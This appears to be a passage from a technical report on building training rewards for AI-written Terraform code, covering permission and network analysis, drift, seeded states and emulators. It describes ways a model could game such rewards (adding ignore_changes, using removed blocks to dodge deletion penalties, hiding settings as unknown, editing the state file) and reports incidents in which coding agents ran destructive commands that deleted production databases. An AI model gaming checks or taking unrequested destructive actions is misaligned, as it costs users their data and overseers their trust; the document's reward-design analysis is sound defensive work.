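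A developer could add such rules to a reward like TerraFormer's, as a level between a successful plan and the intent policy. The model would then learn about some deployment failures without anyone deploying its answers. But a false rule would penalize correct answers. One of the 29 required every virtual machine on a network to specify a source image, because hardly any project used the option that makes this unnecessary.

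Zodiac's rules predict failed deployments, but its method wouldn't work for security. Azure returns an error if a machine and its network card are in different regions, so Zodiac can check its guesses. But AWS would deploy the path to the company's backups without an error. Mining common patterns without that test would be risky, because common practice is often insecure. Alsaid and colleagues cite a survey in which 84.5% of Terraform repositories gave someone or something administrator access by default.

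### Asking whether any path exists

Another approach is to describe the unwanted outcome and have a program search for any way to reach it. For the company, the outcome is that someone on the internet can reach a server whose role can read the backups. Checking for this requires one analysis of permissions and another of the network.

#### Effective permissions

Zelkova, a tool from AWS, translates an access policy into a logical formula about who makes a request, what action they request and which resource it affects. An *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that the policy allows but shouldn't. The solver can either return an example of such a request or prove that none exists for any user or file name.

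*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that lets everyone read a course folder but stops students from reading the exam answers. The paper's tool, Zelkova, compares it with a second policy that lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. It finds that the first policy allows more, since anyone who isn't a student can read the answers.

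This comparison would work well as a reward. The developer could write one policy with the most access the request justifies and another with the least access the application needs. The model's policy would have to fall between them. Without the lower limit, a role with no permissions would pass.

Backes and colleagues found that 99% of these questions took less than 160 milliseconds to solve, although in theory they can be extremely slow. At 160 milliseconds each, asking five questions about each of 100,000 training attempts would take about 22 hours on one processor, and several processors could share the work. Those timings are for single policies, though. Barnett and colleagues extend Zelkova to combinations of policies and model how accounts pass access on to roles. They checked their model against AWS's authorization engine, and several AWS applications now use it.

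Zelkova is an internal AWS service, but customers can get this kind of analysis through IAM Access Analyzer. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes Access Analyzer's engine, which summarizes who can access a resource. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) points out that such tools report excess permissions only after deployment, which is too late for a training reward.

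*How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes another option, Stedi's own analysis of AWS policies, built on Microsoft's Z3 solver. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) mentions IAM Lens, which evaluates AWS policies offline. A training program would still have to replace unknown values in the plan with consistent made-up names before running either kind of tool.

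A solver can prove what a role allows, but not what the application needs. *Permissions on the Loose* uses the application's source code to estimate those needs. In training, the request may be the only information available, so the developer would have to decide how much access the request justifies.

A reward can also use permission analysis to give partial credit. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes earlier tools that measure how permissive a policy is and reduce the number of requests it allows. A reward could use such a measure to score a role that can read one backup higher than a role that can read them all.

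#### Network reachability

A reachability analysis uses the routes and firewall rules to work out which subnets, gateways, load balancers and servers traffic can move between, then searches for a path from the internet to the server. It would find the path through the load balancer as easily as the direct one, without a separate rule for each.

A solver can also do this by treating the address and port of a network message as numbers. Backes and colleagues mention SecGuru, a tool that compares network connectivity policies this way. If the search finds no path, the program has proved that no traffic can reach the server, provided the map is complete and accurate.

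That condition is difficult to meet. Researchers have spent years building programs that use the settings of ordinary routers to predict how traffic flows. Qiu and colleagues note that cloud resources are harder to model because providers don't reveal how those resources work internally. If the program doesn't account for a new type of resource forwarding traffic, it will miss every path through that resource.

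The table compares these analyses as possible parts of a reward. The costs for mined rules and reachability are estimates.

| Analysis | What a pass proves | What it assumes | Cost per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules, as in Zodiac | Nothing, but a violation usually predicts a failed deployment | The provider still behaves as it did during testing | Probably less than a second, once the rules exist |
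| Permission solver | No request of the forbidden kind can succeed | It has every relevant policy and an accurate model of AWS's authorization | Less than 160 milliseconds for 99% of questions about one policy |
| Network reachability | No traffic can get from the internet to the server | It has the whole network and knows how each resource forwards traffic | Probably less than producing the plan |

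No published training run for infrastructure code appears to use any of them in its reward. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* lists Checkov, OPA and cfn-lint as the tools used in four earlier studies of model-written infrastructure code. Khan and colleagues call one component the Security Prover, but it runs OPA and scanners and doesn't train the model.

### One penalty for four resources

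If an analysis finds the path to the backups, the reward can go down, but that doesn't tell the model which of the four parts to change. Suppose GRPO compares these attempts:

- Attempt A keeps all four parts.
- Attempt B removes the server's public address.
- Attempt C opens port 443 only to the company's offices.
- Attempt D moves the backup test and its permission to a separate private server.

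If the reward is 1 when there is no path and 0 otherwise, A scores 0 and the others score 1. The average is 0.75, so A's advantage is −0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of +0.25. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain a part gives a rough idea of how training would treat that part. The last column uses a reward that also requires the intent policy to pass. B and C score 0 there because customers can't use the application.

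| Part of the public server's setup | Path check only | Path check and intent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Public address | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Route to the internet | 0 | 0 |
| Port 443 open to everyone | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Permission to read the backups | −0.25 | −0.75 |

With the path check alone, training discourages all three parts equally, so a model could learn to avoid all of them, including the two the company needs. With the intent policy added, training mainly discourages the permission, which is the part that should change.

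Several repairs may be equally good. For example, the model could run the backup test in a short-lived function instead of on a second server. A reward that checks the outcome would accept both designs, while one that compares the answer with a reference repair would accept only one.

A developer might look for the cause by removing one part at a time and repeating the analysis. Here, removing any of the four breaks the path, so the test would correctly identify all four without showing which one to change. Qiu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested Zodiac's candidate rules. When they changed a configuration without considering other rules, the change broke nearly 17 other candidates on average, about five of them real, so a failed deployment was weak evidence about the rule they meant to test. They had to choose changes that broke as few other rules as possible, and they could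 test some rules only as a group.

A reward that counts violations can also miss partial repairs. In one of the faulty Azure examples, a gateway used a Basic address where Azure required a Standard one. Changing the type fixes that mistake but breaks another rule, because a Standard address can't use dynamic allocation. The number of violations stays the same until the model changes both settings, so the first change alone doesn't raise the reward.

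A feedback loop can give the model more information than a single number does. Khan and colleagues' system turns each failure into a small suggested edit so that the model doesn't rewrite parts that already work. For the company's server, the feedback could list the whole path from the internet, through port 443 and the application's role, to the backups, and include the requirement that customers can still connect.

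## What can a plan miss about infrastructure that already exists?

Most of the plans discussed so far started from an empty AWS account, where Terraform can only create resources. If a company already has a database that holds all its customer records, an edit to the configuration could destroy it. The plan will show this only if the database is recorded in Terraform's state, which lists the resources Terraform manages.

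### Three versions of one firewall

The configuration protects the database with a firewall, which AWS calls a security group:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "db" {
  name   = "records-db"
  vpc_id = aws_vpc.main.id

  ingress {
    from_port       = 5432
    to_port         = 5432
    protocol        = "tcp"
    security_groups = [aws_security_group.app.id]
  }
}
```

Port 5432 is the standard port for a PostgreSQL database, and the `ingress` block lets only the application server connect to it. During an outage, an engineer used the AWS console to open the port to the company's whole private network so she could query the database from another machine. She forgot to close it.

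| Version | Who can connect to port 5432 |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The application server |
| Saved state | The application server |
| Live firewall | Every machine on the private network |

The difference between the live firewall and the other two versions is called *drift*. A default plan can detect drift because it begins with a *refresh*, which reads the live settings of every resource in the state. The plan JSON lists differences between the saved and live settings under `resource_drift`. Differences between the live settings and the configuration lead to the actions under `resource_changes`.

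If a model edits the website and leaves the firewall block alone, the plan for the firewall depends entirely on how someone runs Terraform:

| Type of plan | Reports the drift? | Proposed change | Port after apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | Remove the engineer's rule | Open to the server only |
| With `-refresh=false` | No | None | Open to the whole network |
| With `ignore_changes = [ingress]` in the block | Yes | None | Open to the whole network |
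| With `-refresh-only` | Yes | Record the engineer's rule in the state | Open to the whole network |

Turning off refresh speeds up planning during training because Terraform sends fewer requests to AWS, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan can be incomplete or wrong.

The `ignore_changes` setting is useful when another program is supposed to adjust a value, such as the number of servers in an auto-scaling group. It also makes Terraform ignore later edits to that value in the configuration, so correcting the file would not close the port. A reward for plans with few changes would encourage a model to add this setting.

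An OPA rule can still catch the open port in the `ignore_changes` case, because the plan JSON includes resources that Terraform won't change. These have the action `no-op`, and their `after` values come from the refreshed state. But many rules skip `no-op` entries. If the plan runs without a refresh, `after` contains the old settings from the stored state, and even a rule that checks these entries misses the open port.

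Closing the port is probably right here, but it would be wrong if the company depended on the wider access. HashiCorp suggests a refresh-only plan for intentional changes. Applying one updates only the state, so the next ordinary plan will propose closing the port again unless someone also updates the configuration.

### Resources that never appear

The default plan proposed closing the port because the company wrote its database firewall rules inside the security group's block. If those rules were separate resources, like the application server's rule shown earlier, no block in the configuration would correspond to the engineer's rule. Terraform would then propose no action and leave the port open. The plan JSON would still list the rule under `resource_drift`, as a change to the security group, but only because Terraform manages the group and reads its live rules along with its other settings.

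Refresh reads "all managed remote objects", according to HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command*, and Terraform doesn't search the account for others. In HashiCorp's *Machine-Readable UI*, a drift message can report an update or a deletion, but not a newly discovered resource. If the engineer had also restored a copy of the database from a backup and forgotten about it, no plan for this configuration would mention the copy, even if it were open to the internet.

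Terraform can't easily list everything in an AWS account because AWS doesn't keep one central record of it. A program has to query each service separately. Some commercial tools scan whole accounts this way, but Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that the constant requests are expensive and can exceed AWS's rate limits.

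### Can an agent reconcile the drift?

Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, reads AWS's log of API calls instead. Changes made through Terraform, the console or a script all make API calls, so the log includes resources that Terraform has never managed.

NSync first discards calls that only read information. A language model labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Fixed rules cancel out temporary changes, such as a server that someone created and then deleted. An agent then edits the Terraform files to match the remaining changes. It checks its work with a *drift report*, a shortened plan that lists only the drifted resources and where they appear in the code.

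The team deployed five public Terraform projects on AWS, with 47 to 1,930 resources each, and tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in them. An edit counted as correct if a plan against the true final state contained no actions other than *imports*, which bring existing resources under Terraform's management.

| Agent, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Correct on one attempt | Correct within three attempts |
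|---|---|---|
| General coding agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

Both agents received the API log, so access to the log doesn't explain the gap. The drift report seems to matter most. Without it, NSync's three-attempt score on one project fell from 98% to 60%. The general agent relied on ordinary plans, which treat the old configuration as correct and propose undoing the drift. It sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration instead of updating the file, which was the task.

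However, NSync treats all drift as wanted. It would write the engineer's open port into the configuration, and later plans would report no differences. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. This is much like telling an intentionally public bucket from a mistake, because the log records what the engineer did but may not record why.

### What an empty sandbox can't penalise

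TerraFormer's training didn't deploy anything, so its plans presumably listed only new resources to create, even when the request was to change existing code. A dangerous edit can receive the full reward under those conditions.

Suppose the company's database isn't encrypted. Checkov reports this, and the model adds `storage_encrypted = true`. Earlier examples treated this as an honest repair, and on an empty account it is. But AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing database of this type, so Terraform plans to replace it:

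```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.records",
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  }
}
```

The new database would be encrypted but empty. It would be safer to make an encrypted copy of a backup, create a new database from it, and then switch the application to the new database.

Even changing a resource's label can delete a database. Terraform matches the configuration to the state by address, such as `aws_db_instance.records`. If the model changes the label from `records` to `customers`, HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains that Terraform by default plans to destroy the resource at the old address and create one at the new address. Moving the block into a module has the same effect, which HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* warns can cause downtime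 or data loss.

A `moved` block prevents this:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.records
  to   = aws_db_instance.customers
}
```

Here are the planned actions for the database after four different edits:

| Edit | Empty account | Account with the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Change a tag | `create` | `update` |
| Turn on encryption | `create` | `delete`, then `create` |
| Change the label without a `moved` block | `create` | `delete` at the old address, `create` at the new one |
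| Change the label with a `moved` block | `create` | `no-op`, with the old label under `previous_address` |

All four edits produce the same action in the empty account. According to HashiCorp, Terraform ignores a `moved` block if the old resource never existed, so a model gets no reward there for including one.

Tests of edits to existing code can have the same gap. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) gives models an average of 10 files and a change to make, then runs unit tests on the resulting CloudFormation template. This avoids slow deployments, but a template lists the desired resources rather than the changes AWS would make to a live database.

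### The DataTalks.Club deletion

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Grigorev, describes an incident that shows how much depends on the Terraform state. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the infrastructure of Grigorev's online course platform, DataTalks.Club.

Grigorev was adding a new website to the Terraform setup that managed the platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

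While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied an archive from his old computer. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. This removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups.

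AWS support found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours later. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. (OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes the data as lost, but Grigorev's own account says he got it back.)

The plan's long list of resources to create was the first sign of trouble. In an empty sandbox, a good answer produces the same list, so training there can't teach a model to treat it as a warning. A reward for edits to existing infrastructure could also penalise a plan that creates resources the request says already exist.

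Grigorev has since moved the state to shared storage and turned on deletion protection. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. Some regulated companies are similarly careful. The consulting firm EY, for example, requires human review before any agent-written code reaches production, according to TechTarget's *IT orgs cautiously try AI agents for infrastructure as code*.

The review has to happen before the command runs, because there may be no time to intervene afterwards. In another case, an agent misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

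### A penalty for unexpected deletions

A training program could look for deletions that the request doesn't justify. It would need a state that includes the live database, and it would plan both the original configuration and the model's edited version:

```
unexpected = deletions in the plan for the edited version
             − deletions already in the plan for the original
             − deletions the request calls for

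if any unexpected deletion affects stored data:
    reward = 0
otherwise:
    reward = usual reward − 0.2 for each unexpected deletion
```

Running a plan on the original code first prevents the grading program from penalizing the model for existing problems. For example, if an earlier apply failed halfway, Terraform may plan to replace the damaged resource even if the model changes nothing.

Suppose two attempts give the database a new label, and only one includes a `moved` block. Under TerraFormer's formula in an empty sandbox, both could score 2, so the model would not learn to prefer either. With the penalty and the right state, the attempt without the block scores 0 and the other scores 2. The average is 1, so the attempt with the block gets an advantage of +1, and training pushes the model towards it.

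This penalty has several weaknesses:

- Someone has to decide which deletions each request calls for. "Remove the old test server" is clear, but "clean up what we don't use" isn't.
- Replacing a server is often the normal way to update it. The smaller penalty for resources without stored data reduces this problem, but some servers keep important files on their own disks.
- The safest answer is to change nothing. The intent policy has to ensure that the model still makes the requested change.
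- A model can avoid the word `delete` by writing a `removed` block that tells Terraform to stop tracking the database without destroying it. The records survive, but Terraform no longer manages them. The program should therefore also check that every resource it expects is still in the planned result.
- Some updates destroy data too. Setting the database's `backup_retention_period` to 0 is an ordinary `update`, but AWS then deletes the automatic backups.

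The last problem needs its own rules, because no general test of the action list can identify every harmful update.

### When the plan doesn't contain the answer

Unknown values are most common in new resources. The earlier Rego example missed a public address because the plan marked that one setting as unknown. A plan can also hide a whole group of settings.

The company's application server doesn't declare any extra disks, but the image it starts from might add some, so the AWS provider marks the entire `ebs_block_device` block as unknown. *JSON plan output data missing?*, a question on HashiCorp's forum, shows an example. The readable plan lists nine settings for the disk, including `encrypted`, each marked "known after apply". The JSON plan replaces all nine with `"ebs_block_device": true` under `after_unknown`.

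A policy can report these cases separately:

```
package company.disks

deny contains r.address if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_instance"
  some disk in r.change.after.ebs_block_device
  disk.encrypted == false
}

undecided contains r.address if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_instance"
  r.change.after_unknown.ebs_block_device == true
}
```

The results depend on what the plan contains:

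| Server's extra disks in the plan | `deny` | `undecided` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disk with `encrypted` set to `false` | Lists the server | Empty | Fail |
| One disk with `encrypted` set to `true` | Empty | Empty | Pass |
| Whole block unknown | Empty | Lists the server | No answer |

Without the `undecided` rule, the last case would look like a pass. (A complete policy would need another rule for disks that are in the plan but have an unknown `encrypted` setting.)

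The training program then has to score a rule that has no answer. Suppose an intent policy has five rules, four pass, and the disk rule is undecided. Under TerraFormer's formula, counting the undecided rule as a failure gives a score of 1.8, which penalises an ordinary server. Leaving it out gives a score of 2, because all four remaining rules pass. But then a model that writes an unencrypted disk could gain 0.2 by making the encryption setting depend on a value that AWS supplies later.

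A developer could decide how to score undecided rules before training by running a Terraform plan on the reference configuration. If a rule is undecided in that plan, the program drops it for every attempt at that request. Otherwise, an undecided result counts as a failure, so the model can't gain by hiding the setting. This still penalises a good design that leaves a setting unknown when the reference doesn't.

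### Why can a successful plan fail during apply?

A plan doesn't reserve anything in the cloud, so applying it can fail if the account reaches its *quota*, the maximum number or size of resources that AWS allows it. It can also fail if the credentials let Terraform read a database but not create one, since read access is often enough for planning.

A plan can also miss a name clash. If the model changes the database's Terraform label without adding a `moved` block but keeps its AWS name, Terraform may try to create the new database before it has finished deleting the old one. AWS would reject the duplicate name, and the company could be left with no database.

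Other failures come from the cloud provider's rules. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an outdated machine image, which passes a syntax check but fails when AWS tries to start the server. Sometimes such a failure is welcome. If the database has deletion protection in AWS, the plan can still list its deletion, but AWS blocks it.

Even a correct configuration can fail because of a Terraform plugin or a shortage of machines. In *Automated System Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2020), servers failed to deploy because a plugin didn't record that they needed a private network first. After shutting down a group of servers, the team also couldn't always start the same number again, because Amazon lacked the capacity.

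Someone can also change the infrastructure between plan and apply. Terraform rejects a saved plan if another Terraform run has since updated the state, but this check misses changes made in the console, which don't update the state. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same server, one trying to delete it permanently and the other trying to delete and recreate it. If both keep retrying after errors, the order of their requests determines whether the server still exists at the end.

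Li and colleagues point out that the provider's error arrives late and often doesn't identify the cause, so an agent may not be able to tell whether a quota is full or its request conflicts with another agent's. Their proposed system, CloudWeaver, would check for such conflicts and reserve capacity before sending a request to the cloud.

#### How large is the gap?

A search found no studies of how often model-written Terraform deploys successfully after a successful plan. IaCGen's deployment results are for CloudFormation, and that study has no stage directly comparable to Terraform's plan.

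*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* measured how often valid configurations produced a plan, the step before applying them. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of configurations that passed `validate`, at 85.3%, but only 73.1% of those produced a plan. CodeLlama wrote far fewer valid configurations, but 93.9% of them produced one.

Most of this difference has little to do with AWS. Of the 413 failed plans in the study, 346 failed because the configuration declared a variable and nobody supplied its value. Leaving the value out of the configuration is normal for a database password, which a user should supply separately. A reward that runs `plan` without variable values would encourage the model to write a default password into the file. The training program should supply test values instead.

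Old reference answers can also fail. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) found that only 59% of IaC-Eval's original reference scripts produced a plan. They corrected errors in the scripts before testing models on the benchmark.

### More realistic test environments

The cheapest improvement is a *seeded state*. The developer deploys the original configuration once, saves its state file and deletes the infrastructure. Every training attempt then starts from a copy of that file, so the plan can show updates, replacements and deletions. Yang and colleagues have already used a state file to judge edits, though they also kept live infrastructure running.

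The program has to plan with `-refresh=false`. Otherwise, Terraform would look for the database in AWS, find that it no longer exists and plan to create it. Turning off refresh is reasonable here because the developer wants to test against the saved state. The model must not be able to edit the state file, since removing the database from it would hide the deletion.

A seeded state can't reveal failures during apply. To look for those, a developer can use an *emulator*, a program that imitates AWS on a local computer. Nekrasov and colleagues replaced AWS with an emulator called LocalStack in their version of IaC-Eval, which let them avoid AWS accounts, rate limits, and the risk of creating real resources by accident.

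But emulators are incomplete. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report that the most advanced one covers 95 of more than 240 AWS services, and only part of each. Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026) found that LocalStack covers about 11% of the operations for AWS Network Firewall. If a request needs a missing service, every correct attempt fails. A model could also learn to avoid services that the emulator lacks, or to write configurations that work only in the emulator. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose generating emulators from cloud documentation, which might improve coverage but would miss any behaviour that the documentation leaves out.

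Testing in a short-lived AWS account gives the most realistic result. The test deploys the original configuration, applies the model's edit, checks whether the data survived and deletes everything. But a temporary account can't reproduce a customer's quotas, account-wide permissions or years of manual changes.

| Environment | Dangerous edits | Apply failures | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
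| Empty plan | Misses them | Misses them | Usually seconds |
| Seeded state | Finds planned deletions and replacements | Misses them | About the same as an empty plan |
| Emulator | Finds them for services it imitates well | Finds some | Local computing time |
| Short-lived account | Finds them | Finds most | Minutes, plus cloud fees |

The costs in the table are rough estimates. A training set the size of TerraFormer's has 151,771 requests, so four attempts at each would require about 607,000 deployments. At ten minutes each, including cleanup, they would take about 101,000 hours in total, or just over four days with 1,000 accounts running at once. Qiu and colleagues' test deployments on Azure cost less than a dollar each, so at a similar price the total could approach $600,000.

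A developer could instead use seeded states for every attempt and deploy a random 1% of those that plan successfully. That would be at most about 6,000 deployments, which ten accounts could finish in just over four days. The developer would also learn how often a successful plan leads to a working deployment and, from the failures, which checks to add to the reward.
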